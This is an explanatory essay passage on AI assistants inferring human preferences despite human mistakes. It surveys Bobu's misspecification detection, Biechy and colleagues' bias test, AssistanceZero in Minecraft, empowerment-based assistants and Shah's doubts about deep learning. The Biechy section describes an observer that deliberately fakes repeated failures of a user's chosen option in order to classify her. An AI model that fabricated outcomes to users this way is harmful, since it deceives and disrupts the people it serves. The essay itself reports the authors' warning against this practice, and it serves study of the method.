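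Bobu (2020) suggests in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* that a robot with a low β could instead stop and ask for clarification, or switch to a larger set of possible rewards. But a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong reward that happens to fit the evidence, and only more varied evidence would rule that reward out.

The method attributes a bad fit to the robot's list of rewards because it assumes that H is good at showing what she wants, which wasn't always true. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The best path by the robot's measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration often looked like noise even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't tell a missing reward from a wrong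 model of how people choose.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes fade with practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone still discovering what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Under their weaker assumption, that only her average regret approaches zero, R can do well by predicting each day that she most wants whatever she chose the day before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions loses at most one unit more reward in total than her own mistakes do.

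A menu of three drinks shows why this assumption reveals only her favourite. If H orders coffee every day, she has no regret if coffee is worth 1 and the others 0, but she also has none if all three are worth 1/3. The distance between these two lists of rewards is

√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.82

Whatever R estimates, its average distance from the two lists is therefore at least 0.41. Seeing her choose coffee another thousand times wouldn't lower that minimum. R can't predict whether she would mind if the café ran out of coffee.

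Under their Boltzmann assumption, she chooses using her own estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth. R can then work backwards from how often she has chosen each drink. With two drinks, the estimated gap is

(1/β) × ln(share of coffees / share of teas)

Suppose β = 2 and coffee is really worth one unit more. For the first 100 days, H hasn't noticed the difference and chooses each drink half the time. After that she picks coffee 88% of the time. R's estimate of the gap is about 0.84 after 1,000 days and 0.98 after 10,000, because her early choices make up a shrinking share of the data.

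This works only if R knows β and, more importantly, the human's mistakes diminish over time. Someone who delays every paper she writes, as Alice delayed hers, never makes the later, better choices that would correct R's estimate.

### Testing the user

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user whose bias is permanent. She repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and she updates her beliefs correctly, but from a distorted impression of what happened. An AI system sees only her choices.

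Suppose a person visits two cafés that serve good coffee 40% and 20% of the time, and she remembers half of the bad cups as good. She then remembers good coffee on 40% + ½ × 60% = 70% of her visits to the first café and 20% + ½ × 80% = 60% of her visits to the second. She will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if those were the true rates. An observer who doesn't know how good the cafés are can never tell her apart from that unbiased person. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, even the best possible classifier did no better than chance.

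They propose that the observer should interfere instead of only watching. They designed the method for confirmation bias, in which a person is less likely to notice a failure the more strongly she expects success. Such a person can get stuck with a bad option. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

The observer makes the user's preferred option fail many times in a row. In the main simulation, the user initially expects that option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user expects 23%, which is less than the 33% and 38% she expects from the alternatives, so she usually switches. A biased user barely notices the failures and stays, so the observer can then distinguish the two kinds of user with high accuracy. A gentler version interferes only when the user has picked the option herself. It takes 27 rounds,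 but an unbiased user experiences about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

The biased user in that simulation was extreme. With the numbers Biechy and colleagues chose, she initially noticed about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for many weaker biases, but as the bias weakens, the two users' choices become more alike until the test stops working.

The test cannot detect some biases. Suppose a user misses half of her successes but always notices failures. A café that succeeds 80% of the time then seems to her to succeed 40% of the time. A forced failure looks the same to her as it does to an unbiased user whose café really succeeds 40% of the time, so neither her reaction nor her earlier choices reveal the bias.

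The observer doesn't need to know what the user wants, but instead of one written model it needs two, of what a biased and an unbiased user would each do, and must choose between them. Someone who returns to a café because she likes the owner would also put up with 16 bad cups, so the test would classify her as biased. Biechy and colleagues mention habits and changing goals among other possible explanations for real choices.

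They haven't tested the method on people, and they say 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice. They also argue that real systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests would need consent, low stakes and genuine counter-evidence. Showing the user a true record of her last 50 cups might be one such test.

### Human models trained on recorded play

A team can also record people at work and train a model to behave like them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this for a game in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft. Only the human sees the house's blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

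The assistant's neural network predicts which kind of block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant then searches possible sequences of actions for a good one. It learns by playing many games with a simulated human, so what it learns depends on the quality of that simulation.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two pursued the blueprint as efficiently as they could, one of them with some Boltzmann-like randomness. Three imitated recordings of five real people, who had built houses alone or with an experienced player's help. The other three combined imitation with planning. They searched for actions that would complete the house, but favoured actions that a person would be likely to take. The table shows the best predictor of each data-based kind:

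| Human model | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser with randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers were far too efficient and predicted people badly. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it built much more slowly than a person. Imitation with planning predicted almost as well and built at nearly a human pace.

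Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with models that combined imitation with planning generally did best. The researchers chose one of these best assistants for their main tests. In simulation, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy the experienced human helper built 3%.

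Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. With the new assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

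This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce something useful to real people without a hand-written theory of their errors. The training data came from only five people, yet the assistant worked with others. But the researchers had given those five people their blueprints and so always knew which blocks were mistakes. The assistant also learned what houses look like from a large collection of them. Outside the game, somebody would have to supply the equivalent of a blueprint for the people recorded.

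### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant might help H without inferring what she wants, by making it easier for her to get whatever she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase the influence of a person's actions on what happens next, a quantity called *empowerment*. H's choice between two equally likely actions carries one bit of information about the future if it decides which of two outcomes follows, and none if the same thing happens either way. In the kitchen, such an assistant might unlock the cupboard that holds both the coffee and the tea, without guessing which she wants.

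Measuring this influence is hard when there are many possible futures. The paper estimates it with learned representations of where actions tend to lead. It reports better results than earlier methods on artificial tests and applies the method to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. Routine code is easy to predict, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of an unfinished program is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, leaving less predictable decisions to the programmer. If each next word has a 95% chance and the threshold is one half, the assistant writes 13 words, because 0.95¹³ is 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49.

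These methods need no reward function, but they assume that more control is good for the person who has it. Fred, who smokes every day and wants to stop, might be better off without cigarettes in the house. What a person predictably does can also differ from what they intend. If a programmer always forgets to check whether a file is empty, the most predictable continuation omits the check, and an assistant trained this way may omit it too.

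### What a trained network has learned

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend their approach to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a task, another would judge whether the task was completed, and the assistant would have to find out what the task was. This would give the assistant a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear.

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a very good framework but doubts that they solve the safety problem for systems built by deep learning. Training searches a huge space of programs for one that scores well, and the intelligent behaviour comes from the program it finds. To be safe in the way CIRL describes, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by watching them. But training constrains only the program's behaviour on its training inputs. Many programs would behave the same way on those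 inputs, and only some of them would reason in the way CIRL requires. Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

The Minecraft assistant partly meets this description, since its designers gave it an explicit prediction of the goal and a search procedure. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training, the assistant performed just as well, because the part of the network that picks actions directly had learned enough to work without it. The assistant's results therefore don't show whether it compares possible houses each time or has learned many building habits, such as finishing a wall that someone has started. An assistant that compares houses might behave very differently from one that relies on habits when the building is unlike any in its training.

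The same doubt applies to a network that has learned to predict people. It might represent what they want and where they go wrong, because this would help it predict their behavior in new situations. But an experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that a network can predict behavior without separating the two correctly. They trained a planner and rewards together without the near-optimal start, then moved the walls of the grids but left the rewards in place. This version predicted the moves of all twelve simulated people better than any other learner, with 62 to 73% accuracy, compared with 56 to 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. Yet planning for the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 86% for those inferred with the near-optimal start.

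A likely explanation is that the planner and the rewards only had to work with each other. The network could store H's goals in any code its own planner could read, even one that would give every other planner the wrong goals.

Large language models also learn from what people write about their mistakes, not just from people's behaviour. They can describe the planning fallacy and recognise an expression of regret, and a language model has already served as the bias detector in the RLHF method that varied β. Such a model has learned a good deal about what people call mistakes, but it can predict behaviour without using that knowledge. For example, it could predict that Alice will start her paper on the ninth day without representing the delay as a mistake.
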